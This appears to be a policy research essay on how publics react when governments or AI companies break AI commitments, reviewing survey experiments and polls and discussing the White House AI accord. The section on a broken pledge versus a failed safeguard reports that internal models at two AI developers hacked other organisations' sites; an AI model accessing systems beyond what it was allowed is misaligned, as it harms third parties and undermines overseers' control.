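If this applies to AI, the reaction to a breach will depend on how many people already have firm views on the policy. Few Americans rank AI among their top issues, and the public has had little reason to form an opinion about an incident channel. On that policy, most people resemble Chaudoin's undecided group, so news of a broken promise could move them. More Americans have a view on the speed of AI development, and most think it is too fast. Many would object if the government skipped a safety test to release a model sooner, whether or not an agreement required the test. Those who want the United States to develop AI faster might not mind the broken promise at all.

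Other evidence suggests that promises matter in themselves. Tingley and Tomz (2019), in *International commitments and domestic opinion*, surveyed 2,230 Americans about the same Paris pledge, but this time varied whether the United States had joined. One group read that the government had joined and pledged a 25% cut in emissions, and the other that it had refused to join. Both groups then chose between the same policies, with the same costs and effects. When the choice was between doing nothing and a law that would cut emissions by 25% and add $32 a month to household energy bills, 78% preferred the law if there was a pledge, compared with 64% if there was not. The pledge made a bigger difference when the alternative was a 10% cut for $10 a month. With a pledge, 65% chose the larger cut, compared with 36% without one.

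The pledge also moved people with strong views. Among Republicans, support for the 25% cut over doing nothing rose from 46% to 66%. Telling some respondents explicitly that the agreement had no legal or economic penalties made no difference to their answers, which is encouraging for AI commitments, since they have no penalties either. When Tingley and Tomz raised the monthly cost to $128, the pledge still added 26 points to support for the larger cut over the smaller one, but support reached only 45%, short of a majority.

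The result may differ from Chaudoin's partly because people learned about the breach in a different way. Chaudoin's respondents read about it in an argument from analysts lobbying the president, which anyone with an opinion on trade could dismiss. In the pledge experiment, a note beside each policy stated as fact whether it would honour or violate the promise. Early reports of a broken AI agreement would probably be more like Chaudoin's version, with one side making an accusation and the other disputing it. The pledge experiment also compared joining with an outright refusal to join. The refusal may have lowered support for climate action in the other group, which would account for part of the 29 points.

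The two studies by Tingley and Tomz also seem to conflict. In one, 64% approved of a government that pledged a 25% cut and delivered 5%. In the other, 65% wanted the full 25% when the alternative was 10%. This is probably because people in the first study rated one outcome, while those in the second compared two. People seem willing to approve of a small cut until someone, such as a critic, compares it with the promised one.

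How much a government promises also matters. In a follow-up with 1,248 people, 36% preferred a 25% cut to a 10% cut when there was no pledge. A pledge of 10% lowered that share to 28% because it made the smaller cut look good enough. A pledge of 25% raised it to 65%, but a pledge of 30% raised it only to 57%, because both cuts then broke the promise. For AI, a modest commitment might therefore hold back public demand for anything stronger. If Washington and Beijing promise only to open a channel, a government that opens it and never uses it can say that it kept its word, and voters may agree.

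In *Do Pledges Bind?*, Casler, Clark and Zucker (2024) kept the policy the same and varied only what people were told about the promise. In April 2024, about 2,000 Americans read that a fictional President Smith supported electric vehicles, wind turbines and other renewable energy after the country had pledged to halve its emissions. Half of them also read that, according to independent monitors, these policies made the country much more likely to meet its pledge. On a scale from 0 to 1, average approval was 0.55 without this sentence and 0.58 with it, a small but statistically significant gain of 0.037.

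Two years earlier, another experiment by the same researchers described Smith as enacting either policies that met the pledge or policies that prevented the country from meeting it. Average approval was 0.73 in the first case and 0.28 in the second, a gap about twelve times as large as in the 2024 experiment. The comparison suggests that most of the disapproval is about the policy and little is about the broken promise. It isn't conclusive, because good news tends to move people less than bad news, and respondents in the 2024 control group may have assumed that Smith's policies were already on track to meet the pledge. The monitors' sentence could also have raised approval by making the policies sound effective, regardless of the promise. The earlier sample also contained 609 Democrats and only 188 Republicans, and the gap was about 0.6 among Democrats and 0.14 among Republicans, so the average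 probably overstates the national reaction.

### When one promise conflicts with another

Governments sometimes break one agreement in order to keep another. A country that banned imports of AI systems from places with weak safety rules might keep a safety commitment but violate trade law. In 2020, researchers surveyed 2,945 people in Switzerland about a conflict of this kind. Respondents read that the country needed trade-related measures to meet its Paris Agreement targets, such as a border tax on carbon-intensive imports, a subsidy for climate-friendly Swiss products, or a tax on all carbon-intensive goods wherever they came from.

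One group also read that the border tax and the subsidy were incompatible with World Trade Organization law and could lead to a legal case against Switzerland. Their support for those two measures was about 0.4 points lower on a five-point scale. Support for the general tax, which was legal, rose slightly. Bad news about a measure's legality changed support almost twice as much as good news did. Most people still supported the two illegal measures, because they had been very popular to begin with.

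A third group was also told that other countries might retaliate economically. This made no further difference, so the prospect of a public case against their country seems to have been enough. A government that broke an AI agreement without sanctions might therefore still face opposition at home if an official body could declare a breach. The US-China commitments have no such body. Unlike in Chaudoin's study, people on both sides of the trade debate reacted in the experiment, but supporters of free trade reacted more strongly than protectionists, who already liked border taxes and subsidies.

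The Swiss results suggest that a government that breaks an AI agreement may lose some support but keep a majority if it can show that it did so for another goal the public strongly supports, such as preventing a cyberattack. The Swiss vote on trade and treaties, so they know more about them than most publics do. A less informed public might react less to the legal objection.

### From approval to votes

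People's approval of a policy may not determine how they vote. Tingley and Tomz asked about the government's actions, and they note that the effects might have been smaller if they had asked about politicians, whom people judge on many other things. In late 2022, Casler and colleagues tried to get closer to an election by showing 2,013 American adults ten pairs of imaginary candidates for president in 2028. The candidates varied at random in twelve features, including party, age, tax policy and whether they would meet the country's Paris pledge.

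Candidates who would keep the pledge won 53% of their contests, compared with 47% for those who would not. This 6-point gap was larger than the effect of a candidate's position on healthcare or immigration, but much smaller than the 16 points candidates lost by promising tax cuts only for the rich. Among Democrats, the penalty for dropping the pledge was 13 points, while Republicans slightly preferred candidates who dropped it.

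Party loyalty offset much of the penalty for rejecting the pledge. When a Democrat faced a Republican, Democratic respondents chose their own party's candidate 67% of the time, and 60% of the time if that candidate rejected the pledge. The penalty was 14 points when two Democrats competed, as in a primary. A president who breaks an AI agreement might therefore have more to fear from rivals in his own party than from the other party, if his own party cares about the agreement. The experiment also showed every respondent the pledge ten times, whereas many voters in a real campaign would never hear about a broken commitment to report AI incidents.

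Republicans did not penalize the candidates who said they dropped the pledge to keep fossil fuel energy cheap. When Casler and colleagues described President Smith's broken pledge without giving a reason, Republicans disapproved somewhat. The two experiments differed in other ways, so the reason may not explain the whole difference. But an American president who broke an AI agreement would almost certainly say he had to do it to stay ahead of China, and nobody has tested how much of the penalty would remain if he gave that explanation.

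## When another country breaks the agreement

If China broke an AI agreement, Americans would have to decide whether the United States should keep complying. The idea of conditional support predicts that many would want to stop, because an agreement achieves less once a major member cheats and it seems unfair to carry a burden that another country is avoiding. Researchers have tested this prediction mostly on climate agreements, and their results conflict.

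### A reassuring result on climate

The most optimistic finding comes from Beiser-McGrath and Bernauer's *Commitment-Failures Are Unlikely to Undermine Public Support for the Paris Agreement* (2019). For this study, the polling company Ipsos surveyed 3,000 people in China and 3,007 in the United States through its online panels in November and December 2016. Ipsos set quotas for age, gender, income, employment and region, but recruited Chinese respondents only in first- and second-tier cities, the country's largest and most developed.

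The study randomly assigned respondents to six groups. One group saw no figures, and the other five first saw real figures on coal use over the previous few years, in words and in a graph. Of these five, one saw only its own country's figures. The other four saw their own country's figures alongside those of the rival superpower, of Britain, of other countries whose coal use had risen, or of other countries whose coal use had fallen.

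Everyone then took part in a conjoint experiment, choosing between two climate agreements five times. The agreements varied in six features:

- the yearly cost to each household
- how legally binding the agreement was
- whether countries settled the details alone or together
- which of the large emitters took part
- how many countries took part
- how much money went to regions that depend on coal

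People in both the United States and China preferred cheap agreements with legal force, joint decisions and many members, including the biggest emitters. Americans cared especially about whether China took part, and Chinese respondents cared more about legal status. The most popular agreement had around a 90% chance of being accepted in the United States and 80% in China, compared with 15% and 25% for the least popular.

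The coal figures changed these preferences only slightly. The largest fall that Beiser-McGrath and Bernauer report in support for the most popular agreement was 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1, after people read that coal use had risen in Britain, and support still stayed above 0.75. The fall was probably among Americans, since Chinese support started at around 0.8 and a fall of 0.12 would have taken it below 0.75. Chinese respondents hardly reacted to any of the news about other countries.

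Americans who read that Chinese coal use had risen became more willing to include China in the agreement and more supportive of making it legally binding. Americans also minded household costs less when they read that other countries' coal use was rising than when they read that it was falling, which is the opposite of what conditional support predicts. However, the news about China may not explain the increased support for a legally binding agreement, because that support also grew among Americans who read only about coal use in the United States.

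### What a choice between two agreements leaves out

The study's title goes further than its evidence. Participants read about coal use, which a country can increase without breaking a commitment. Under the Paris Agreement, China had promised only that its emissions would stop rising by about 2030, so an American who learned that Chinese coal use was up might have worried about the climate but had no particular reason to feel cheated.

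A bigger problem is that the published methods describe no option to reject both agreements, a common weakness of conjoint experiments. If the share of Americans who wanted any climate agreement had fallen from, say, 70% to 40% after the news about China, but people still ranked the agreements in the same order, the results would have been the same.

The fall of 0.12 therefore means only that the favourite agreement became less popular relative to other agreements, and the 0.75 is not the share of the public that wants an agreement. However, Beiser-McGrath and Bernauer found good evidence for the narrower claim that bad news about other countries' emissions does not make people want a much weaker kind of climate agreement.

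Most Chinese respondents also answered incorrectly that China's coal use had not risen, although the figures showed that it had. Beiser-McGrath and Bernauer suspect that the political climate in China played a part, though some people may have focused on a small dip in 2011–2012. Respondents did much better on the questions about other countries, and excluding those who answered incorrectly made little difference to the results. Still, many people in China would probably not accept a report that Beijing had broken an AI agreement.

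Beiser-McGrath and Bernauer limit their conclusion to climate. They think reciprocity still matters in trade and security, and that climate has become an exception because many people now see cutting emissions as right whatever other countries do. They also concede that burning less coal cleans the local air, so people benefit even if no other country follows.

### When the other country stays out

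In another survey, which did not use a forced choice, researchers asked American and Chinese college students and adults whether they supported their own country signing a climate treaty that would commit it to cutting emissions. Some learned that the other country would sign, some that it would not, and some learned nothing about its decision. Knowing that the other country would not sign lowered average support among students and adults in both countries. Knowing that it would sign raised support among American adults, made no noticeable difference among American students, and slightly lowered Chinese support, though not by a statistically significant amount.

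*Improving Public Support for Climate Action Through Multilateralism* (Bechtel, Scheve and van Lieshout, 2021) tests the claim that the public doesn't care what other countries do. In April 2019, the researchers asked 6,000 people in France, Germany and the United Kingdom whether they approved of their country adopting a carbon tax. Support was about 53% when the country acted alone and 60% when other major economies adopted the tax too.

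The study also tested why other countries' participation affects support. Among respondents who read that most experts expected the tax to avoid only a few of the damaging consequences of climate change, support was about 54% whether or not other countries took part. Among those who read that the tax would avoid most of the damage, other countries' participation still raised support by about 6 points. If people cared only about whether the policy worked, participation should have made no difference to this second group. Fairness is a likely reason that it did, since people were clearly more likely to expect a fair distribution of costs when other countries joined.

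In a second experiment, which included Americans, the same researchers asked people to choose between pairs of scenarios describing what their own country and other major economies would do. Support for a scenario was about 5 points higher when other countries put most of their climate money into cutting emissions.

These studies measured support more directly than Beiser-McGrath and Bernauer did, and together they are strong evidence that people respond to what other countries do. But a country that refuses to join may anger people less than one that signs and cheats, because it breaks no promise. Refusal is also public and certain, while the public usually hears about cheating as an accusation. A fair guess from the carbon tax figures is that losing a major partner would lower support for a climate policy by several percentage points, which could end a majority of 53% but not one of 75%.

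### Blaming the violator

People can also condemn a side that breaks the rules and still support the rules. In 2019, researchers described a civil war in an unnamed country to about 6,250 people in the United States, the United Kingdom and France. The description said that the government was either "following" or "violating" international laws on how to fight, and did the same for the rebels, but was otherwise identical. On a scale from 0 to 1, average approval of each side was between 0.55 and 0.60 when it followed the law and about 0.35 to 0.40 when it did not.

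Reading that one side had broken the law did not change how people judged the other. If Americans reasoned this way about AI, they would think less of China for cheating but would not see it as an excuse for the United States to cheat. However, the respondents were judging a war their own country was not fighting, and people may be less even-handed when their country is one of the parties.

Disapproval led to only weak support for punishment. The researchers asked Americans about economic policy on a scale where 1 meant sanctions, 4 meant doing nothing and 7 meant foreign aid. The average was 5.0 for a government that followed the law and 4.5 for one that broke it, so respondents on average leaned slightly towards aid even for the violator. In a follow-up with 549 Americans in 2024, the gap in approval was wider when the United States had important interests in the conflict, which suggests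 that people don't abandon the rules just because the stakes rise. The researchers did not ask whether the laws of war were still worth having.

Banning US companies from selling sensitive high-tech products to China would be an obvious punishment for a Chinese breach, but seven in ten Americans already wanted such a ban in a May poll reported in NPR's *As Trump goes to China, what do Americans say about tariffs* (2026). If a survey after a breach also found 70% support, it would show no effect from the breach.

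### Half-measures from a rival

An experiment on the US-China trade war more closely resembled the situation of a country whose partner lets it down. In April and May 2023, researchers asked 1,913 Americans and 1,601 Chinese citizens to imagine that one government had removed tariffs on $100 billion of the other's goods as a first step towards ending the trade war. In the scenario, the other government then removed tariffs on $150 billion, $100 billion or $50 billion of goods in return, or on none. Respondents said whether they approved of how their own country had handled the situation. The table shows approval when their own country had moved first.

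| What the other side gave in return | Americans | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| $150 billion | 77% | 76% |
| $100 billion | 79% | 76% |
| $50 billion | 63% | 67% |
| Nothing | 60% | 63% |

Support fell almost as much when the rival gave $50 billion as when it gave nothing, and the small differences between the two were not statistically significant in either country. Respondents were far more lenient when their own country gave back half. After China had moved first, 69% of Americans approved when the United States returned $50 billion, compared with 72% when it matched China in full and 45% when it gave nothing.

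This asymmetry could cause problems for an AI incident channel. If each government reported about half of what it should, both publics might think their own side had behaved reasonably and the other had not kept the agreement. The climate experiments on partial compliance fit this pattern, since Americans gave their own government most of the credit for a small cut in emissions until someone criticised it.

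In the trade experiment, the rival broke no promise because it had never agreed to match the first move. The shortfall was also a clear number, unlike a shortfall in reporting AI incidents. Respondents rated how their country had handled the exchange, so low approval might mean that they wanted to withdraw the concession or only that they thought their leaders naive. When their country moved first and got nothing back, 60% of Americans and 63% of Chinese respondents still approved.

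### Why AI may differ from climate

A climate agreement can still achieve most of its purpose if one country cheats, because each country's cuts reduce warming a little whatever the others do. Some dangers from AI might work differently, because the least careful party could determine the level of risk for everyone.

A small example shows how much this matters. It is reasoning with invented numbers, not evidence. Suppose that ten countries have an agreement.

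In the climate case, unchecked emissions would do $100 billion of damage, and each country's cuts prevent $10 billion of it. If one country cheats, $10 billion of damage occurs and the agreement keeps 90% of its value.

In one AI case, developers in any of ten countries could cause a serious accident on their own. The yearly chance is 1% in a country that keeps the safety rules and 10% in one that breaks them. The chance of at least one accident in a year is 9.6% (1 − 0.99¹⁰) if all ten countries keep the rules, 17.8% if one breaks them, and 65.1% if all do.

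In another AI case, there is a 10% chance that the next generation of systems has a hidden flaw that would cause a disaster everywhere. A safety test would catch the flaw, but it prevents the disaster only if all ten countries run it. If even one country skips the test, the chance of disaster is 10%, the same as if all ten had skipped it.

| | All keep the rules | One breaks them | All break them | Share of the benefit lost to one breach |
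|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate damage | $0 | $10 billion | $100 billion | 10% |
| AI, separate accidents | 9.6% | 17.8% | 65.1% | 15% |
| AI, shared flaw | 0% | 10% | 10% | 100% |

So a breach is not always worse for an AI agreement than for a climate agreement. If the danger is separate accidents, such as AI agents shutting down a hospital in one country and a port in another, the other nine countries still have good reason to keep the rules. If one of them also stopped following the rules, the chance of an accident would rise from about 18% to 25%. But if the danger is a shared flaw, their caution protects nobody once a single country has skipped the test. A voter who believed the danger was a shared flaw would be sensible to stop supporting the agreement, or to insist on inspections that make skipping the test impossible.

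A country also gains more from breaking an AI agreement than a climate agreement. A country that breaks its emissions pledge gets somewhat cheaper energy, but one that breaks limits on AI development might get a military or economic lead over countries that kept them. Its partners would then lose some of the agreement's protection and also fall behind.

The commitments that Trump and Xi made in the autumn don't limit development, so neither government would fall behind by keeping them. The United States benefits from the incident channel by receiving China's reports. If Beijing stayed silent, Washington would lose most of that benefit, but it would gain little by leaving and would give up the chance of a warning about a later incident. Support for the channel might therefore survive a breach more easily than support for a joint limit on training powerful models.

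This assumes that people think about how an agreement works, and the carbon tax experiment gives mixed evidence that they do. Telling Europeans that the tax would achieve little removed the extra support that came from having partners, but it did not lower support for acting alone, which stayed slightly above half. Many people seem to back climate action without expecting much from it. It is doubtful that they feel a similar duty about AI safety, which has been a public issue for a much shorter time.

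### People who already expect cheating

News of a breach can change people's minds only to the extent that it surprises them. If a person already thinks there is a probability *q* that the rival will cheat, learning for certain that it cheated raises her estimate by 1 − *q*. Suppose that going from no suspicion to certainty would lower her chance of supporting the agreement by 50 percentage points. The news would then lower it by 40 points if she had put the chance of cheating at 20%, but by only 5 points if she had put it at 90%, because she had already allowed for cheating when she decided whether to support the agreement.

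In the coal experiment, support fell most after news about Britain, although British coal use affects the climate far less than Chinese coal use. One possible explanation is that Americans in 2016 already assumed China was burning more coal but expected better of Britain. Beiser-McGrath and Bernauer did not test this.

Most Americans seem to doubt that China would comply with an international AI agreement. In a May 2024 poll of 2,000 registered voters, 74% had no trust in the Chinese Communist Party to comply with potential international agreements to limit AI development, 14% had some, 4% had a great deal and 9% didn't know, according to America's New Majority Project's *Rapid Development of AI Technology & the Chinese Threat* (2024). McLaughlin & Associates ran the poll with Gingrich360, the company of former Republican House Speaker Newt Gingrich.

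The wording probably pushed the figure up. People could choose only a great deal of trust, some trust or none, so voters with slight trust had no answer that fit. The question also named the Communist Party instead of China, and it came right after one that raised the prospect of the party becoming the world leader in AI.

Distrust varied widely between groups. America's New Majority Project reports that 82% of Republicans and 66% of Democrats had no trust in the party to comply. The share was 89% among the oldest voters and 30% among Generation Z, though the Generation Z sample was small. If surprise drives the reaction to a breach, the reaction would be strongest among Democrats and young people. That would be bad for an agreement, because Democrats are also more likely than Republicans to want the United States to coordinate with other countries on AI.

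No later poll appears to have repeated the question, and views of China have improved since. *As Fears of China Wane, Americans Favor Greater Engagement with Beijing* (Kafura, 2026) reports that in a July survey by the Chicago Council on Global Affairs, Americans rated China 39 on average on a scale from 0 (very negative) to 100 (very positive), up from 26 in August 2024. Democrats averaged 45 and Republicans 31. Fifty-seven percent of Americans favoured friendly cooperation and engagement with China, and 40% favoured limiting the growth of its power, although most Republicans who identify with Trump's MAGA movement preferred limiting its power.

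American views of China have warmed, but few Americans see it as an ally. In the May poll reported by NPR, 37% of Americans called China a rival, 21% an adversary and only 2% an ally. The Economist and YouGov asked a similar question just after the Shenzhen talks. YouGov's *Americans are divided about Trump's meeting with Xi and Putin* (2026) reports that 28% considered China an enemy, 32% unfriendly, 17% friendly and 4% an ally.

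People can like a country without trusting it to keep its word, and the closest newer survey questions only partly measure that trust. Pew Research Center's *Trust in the EU, U.S. and China to regulate use of AI* (2025), a survey of 25 countries, found that a median of 27% trusted China to regulate AI effectively and 60% did not. For the United States, the figures were 37% and 48%. These results are a poor guide to whether people expect Beijing to comply with an AI agreement, because a government can regulate its companies strictly and still hide an accident from a rival. In *Trust in China*, the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, asks whether people trust China to act responsibly in the world. In 2026, 28% did, up eight points from a year earlier.

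If trust in Beijing's compliance has risen along with these figures, a breach now would surprise people more than it would have in 2024. Better relations may therefore raise support for an AI agreement and also make that support easier to lose.

Expecting a rival to cheat doesn't stop people from wanting an agreement with it. *Americans support arms control talks with Russia and China* (Smetana, Vranka and Rosendorf, 2024) reports an Ipsos survey of 1,000 Americans from September and October 2023. Eighty-eight percent supported nuclear arms control talks with China, and only 14% opposed negotiating a new treaty with Russia, which had suspended its participation in the existing one earlier that year. The most common argument against talks was that the other side would cheat, which 39% chose for China and 29% for Russia. When the existing treaty with Russia expired in early 2026, 91% favoured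 capping the US and Russian arsenals, according to NTI's *What Do Americans Love More than Apple Pie?*.

Most of these people probably don't expect the other side to comply. They may think a treaty with some cheating is better than no treaty, or that inspectors would catch the cheating. Smetana and colleagues warn that politicians could easily exploit the fear of cheating, and they advise supporters of arms control to explain how verification works.

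### Carrying on alone

If China broke a limit on AI development, Americans would have to decide whether to accept restraint while a rival moved ahead. Several pollsters have asked similar questions, but always about domestic rules and never after a breach. Swartz (2026), in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, reports that a majority of 2,702 registered voters in April preferred stricter AI regulation even if it might give China the lead. In a September Politico poll described by Goddard (2026), in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*, 63% saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but respondents were split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and perhaps fall behind to reduce that risk. Trump's voters were especially likely to prioritize keeping the lead.

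The 2024 poll on trust in the Communist Party also suggests that the thought of a Chinese lead can shift opinion on AI a lot. At the start, 66% of voters preferred limits on AI development and 19% preferred development as quickly as possible. When pollsters asked again after the questions about China, support for limits had dropped to 50% and support for speed had risen to 33%. The pollsters had not said that China had broken any agreement. Some of the change may come from asking the question twice, since no control group answered it twice without hearing about China, but 16 points is a large fall after only a few sentences.

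Half of the voters still wanted limits, and those who changed their minds may not have rejected safety rules for good. Some might accept national rules instead, since Americans in Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment had no clear preference for international rules over national ones.

In a survey by the Program for Public Consultation (2025), the Americans who backed a treaty on autonomous weapons had first read that violators would gain an advantage. But the proposed treaty would have let a UN agency inspect every member's weapons. The Trump-Xi commitments include no inspections, so Americans who worry about cheating have less reason to keep supporting them.

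## When an AI company breaks a commitment

Governments make international agreements on AI, but companies build and run the systems. A company that builds advanced AI models (a developer) can break a voluntary promise to its own government or the public that is not part of any international agreement. It can also put its government in breach of an agreement. If a Chinese developer hid an accident from its government, China could not report it through the incident channel, and Americans might still accuse China of breaking its word.

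### The White House Accord

The main promise by AI companies is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI. Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's SpaceX signed it on 29 September 2026. Some reports list SpaceX as xAI, the name of its AI business.

The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the accord at length. Each company promised to monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, and to have an internal team check that this monitoring works. Each also promised to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator, and to have an independent board committee receive the reports and make sure problems are fixed.

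The text contained no dates. The White House published dates on 3 December after officials met the companies, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). The last column of the table is a judgement about how easily outsiders could identify a breach.

| Deadline | Commitment | Could outsiders tell? |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Hardly, and an existing team might count |
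| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | Yes, if the company names the auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | Yes, though a vague roadmap might count |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | Hardly |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim for the board's independent committee to have met about compliance | No, because a company can say it aimed to |

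The auditors have no deadline for finishing. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord is not a law, and that it doesn't set up a common government-appointed auditor or specify a single testing method. A company could therefore hire an auditor on 30 December, give it a narrow task and still meet the deadline for hiring one.

The accord carries no legal penalty of its own. Trump called it "morally binding", according to EconoTimes' *Poll Finds 56% Disapprove of Trump's Handling of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, can act against companies that deceive the public and has done so over broken privacy promises. A company that advertised its compliance and then broke the accord might therefore face some legal risk. Otherwise, it would face only bad publicity.

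### A broken pledge or a failed safeguard

A safety incident is not necessarily a breach. *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (Center for American Progress, 2026) reports that in July, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that internal models had hacked other organisations' sites, including Hugging Face's. These incidents can't have broken the accord, which didn't exist yet, but people could still ask whether the companies had broken their own earlier promises.

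A similar hack now would be harder to classify. Each company has promised controls to "ensure that its models do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". A critic could say that any hack breaks this promise. The company could reply that it promised to run controls and did run them, but they failed.

A company that has no auditor on 1 January will have broken its pledge even if its models have harmed nobody. That breach would be much easier to prove than the one after a hack, but far fewer people would care about it.

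This makes real events hard to interpret. If support for regulation jumped after a hack, the cause might be fear of the technology rather than a broken promise. The climate experiments with the fictional President Smith are consistent with this, since participants seemed to react much more to the policy than to the pledge.

### Whom the public can blame

People who learn that a developer has broken a commitment can blame the company, the government that should have supervised it, the agreement itself, or all three.

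A breach damages an agreement least when people blame only the company, because they can want the company punished and still value the rule. The response to the July incidents mostly took this form. State attorneys general opened investigations into OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack, and some members of Congress demanded hearings. Customers are less likely to punish a company. Malhotra (2019) cites evidence that consumers are sensitive to price and care little about corporate responsibility. Few Americans trust the leaders of AI companies, so a breach might not surprise the public much.

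Blame could shift to the government if it had vouched for the company. Trump signed the accord himself and, according to EconoTimes, wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needed was a "strong and smart" president. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll in November, 56% of registered voters disapproved of his handling of AI and 26% approved. The poll asked about his handling of AI overall, before any of the accord's deadlines had passed, so it can't show how voters would react to a breach. But he has few approving voters to lose on this issue.

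Foreign critics have their own reason to blame the US government. In a post around the start of September, China's state broadcaster, CCTV, set out conditions for AI talks with Washington. It argued that the United States should first prove that any rules worked equally well against its own companies, and should investigate those companies and subject them to third-party audits. By that standard, a breach by one American developer would count as a failure by the United States and give China a reason to hold back.

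The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank that wanted the talks to go ahead, answered that the United States was already meeting most of this demand. It cited the state investigations and an Illinois law that will require independent audits of the most advanced models from January 2028. But the same report says that Washington had floated asking American and Chinese laboratories to "police themselves". If an agreement relied on self-policing, a government could not easily claim to have supervised the laboratories.

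In *Citizen preferences on private-public co-regulation in environmental governance*, Kolcava, Rudolph and Bernauer (2021) tested whether a government that shares the design of rules with companies also spreads the blame. They surveyed 1,941 Swiss voters in late 2019 about a policy to cut either pesticide use or investment in fossil fuels. Within each topic the policy was the same, but some respondents read that parliament had drawn it up, and others that a commission of business and campaign groups had proposed it and parliament had adopted it. Respondents were then told either that the policy had met its target or that it had missed it, and picked up to three actors who were responsible.

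The share naming parliament was about 5 percentage points lower when business and campaign groups had designed the policy. The drop was similar whether the policy succeeded or failed, so parliament got slightly less credit for success and slightly less blame for failure. If this carries over to AI, a White House that lets companies write their own rules would escape only a small part of the responsibility when a company breaks them.

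None of these studies measured whether people who blame a company or a government also turn against an international agreement. Blaming the agreement is the most harmful, because it can convince people that no rule will control AI companies. People's earlier expectations of the companies' promises affect how likely they are to reach that conclusion.

### How a pledge lowers demand for rules

Companies may make promises partly to avoid laws. Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, tested whether this works on voters, environmental activists and government officials. They asked how much people supported strict environmental rules, such as a government ban on plastic packaging for food and drinks, then described steps that companies might take voluntarily and asked again.

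Companies made their containers with either 70% recycled content (the ambitious version) or 30% (the modest version), and either every company in the industry took part or only half did. Even the modest steps made all three groups less keen on strict rules, and the effect was strongest when the whole industry joined.

Malhotra later described simulations based on the results, in which supporters of regulation won in 68% of cases when companies took no voluntary action. That share fell to 4% when every company took ambitious steps and to 16% when every company took modest ones. The modest steps therefore achieved about four-fifths of the reduction from ambitious steps (52 of 64 points) with much less effort. He concluded that greenwashing, or making a business look greener than it is, may be effective when an entire industry does it.

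Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, also presented the accord as broad, saying that "the leaders of every major American lab" had committed to controls and several layers of audits. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, but most voters probably don't know that. If people judge AI companies as they judged packaging companies, the accord may have reduced the demand for AI laws before any company had done anything.

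Malhotra and colleagues' results call for caution because they asked the same people twice, and some may have changed their answers because they thought they were expected to. The results also may not apply to AI, since plastic packaging is a familiar nuisance that few people fear will get out of control. In similar experiments by legal scholars, support for laws requiring a change in business practices rose when companies announced that they were making the change themselves, though the results depended on people's politics.

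The credibility of a company's pledge also seems to matter. *Voluntary business initiatives can reduce public pressure for regulating firm behaviour abroad* (2021) reports a survey experiment with 1,564 people in Switzerland, around a national referendum on the human rights and environmental conduct of companies abroad. About 60% initially supported state intervention. Voluntary initiatives by companies reduced that support, but only credible ones did so substantially. This is in slight tension with the finding that modest steps work nearly as well as ambitious ones, though a modest promise can still be credible. The result also implies that a company caught breaking its pledge would lose much of the protection from public pressure for regulation that the pledge had given it.

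### When the pledge looks empty

The closest test of that implication is *Greenwashing and public demand for government regulation* (Kolcava, 2022), which reports a survey of 2,112 Swiss adults in November and December 2019. Each person read about one industry, either supermarkets and their plastic waste or car importers and their emissions. One group then read a neutral text about parliamentary procedure. A second group read about the industry's voluntary efforts, such as the supermarkets' promise to replace plastic packaging with paper and other materials. A third group read the second group's text followed by what looked like a magazine article accusing the industry of greenwashing. The supermarket version said that disposable paper products were no better for the environment than plastic ones and that companies' green claims were often "a bold lie".

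The accusation reduced people's trust in the companies. Their agreement that the voluntary measures worked was 0.68 points lower on a seven-point scale than the neutral group's, a drop of about a sixth. They also agreed more strongly that protecting the environment was not in the companies' economic interest.

Kolcava asked whether the law should require companies to publish reports on their progress, and whether it should drastically cut the use of disposable products or of petrol and diesel cars. Averaged over both industries, people who read the accusation were not significantly more supportive of either idea than the neutral group. They were 0.16 points more supportive of mandatory reports than people who had read only the companies' promises, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

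With about 700 people in each group, the study was large enough to detect a big shift in answers about laws. If those answers varied about as much as answers on whether the measures worked, the margin of error for a difference between two groups was roughly 0.17 points, a quarter of the drop in faith in the measures.

The effect may have been small partly because many people already wanted rules. Support for mandatory reports averaged about 4.9 out of 7 in the neutral group, and people supported cutting disposable products more than cutting petrol and diesel cars. The accusation had more effect in the car group, where it raised support for mandatory reports by 0.27 points compared with the promises alone. It also led people in that group to expect regulation to cost consumers less, perhaps because companies that had done little still had cheap improvements to make.

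The effects also differed by politics. On the left, and among people who cared most about the environment, reading about the companies' promises lowered support for regulation, as it had in the American experiments. The accusation then raised support again, but no higher than in the neutral group. On the right, and among people who cared less about the environment, the accusation raised support above the neutral group's level, in some cases significantly. Kolcava suggests that the first group learned little from the accusation that they hadn't already suspected. These traits were not randomly assigned, so the differences are weaker evidence than the main results.

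The article accused the companies of making a promise that was not worth much, but did not say they had broken it. A supermarket could have replaced every plastic tray with paper, as promised, and still faced the same criticism. People might react more strongly to a company that promised to hire an auditor and never did, because it would have broken its word more plainly.

### More rules, or less faith in rules

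When an AI company breaks a commitment, people might conclude that promises are not enough and demand binding rules. They might instead give up on regulation because they decide that powerful companies will ignore any rule.

The Swiss results give the first prediction modest support. The accusation raised demand for rules among some people, mainly those who had wanted fewer rules, and among others it mostly cancelled the effect of the promises. The results don't support the second prediction, because people lost faith in voluntary measures without becoming less supportive of laws. But neither Kolcava's study nor the other corporate experiments here tested a broken law, the case where giving up on rules would make most sense.

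For AI, the modest version of the first prediction seems most likely. In the AI Policy Institute's June poll, two-thirds of voters already preferred mandatory guardrails to a ban on more powerful AI, which limits how much a breach could raise support for such rules. If the Swiss pattern held in the United States, Republicans' views would change most, because they start with more doubts about regulation. But they might defend the accord because their own president signed it.

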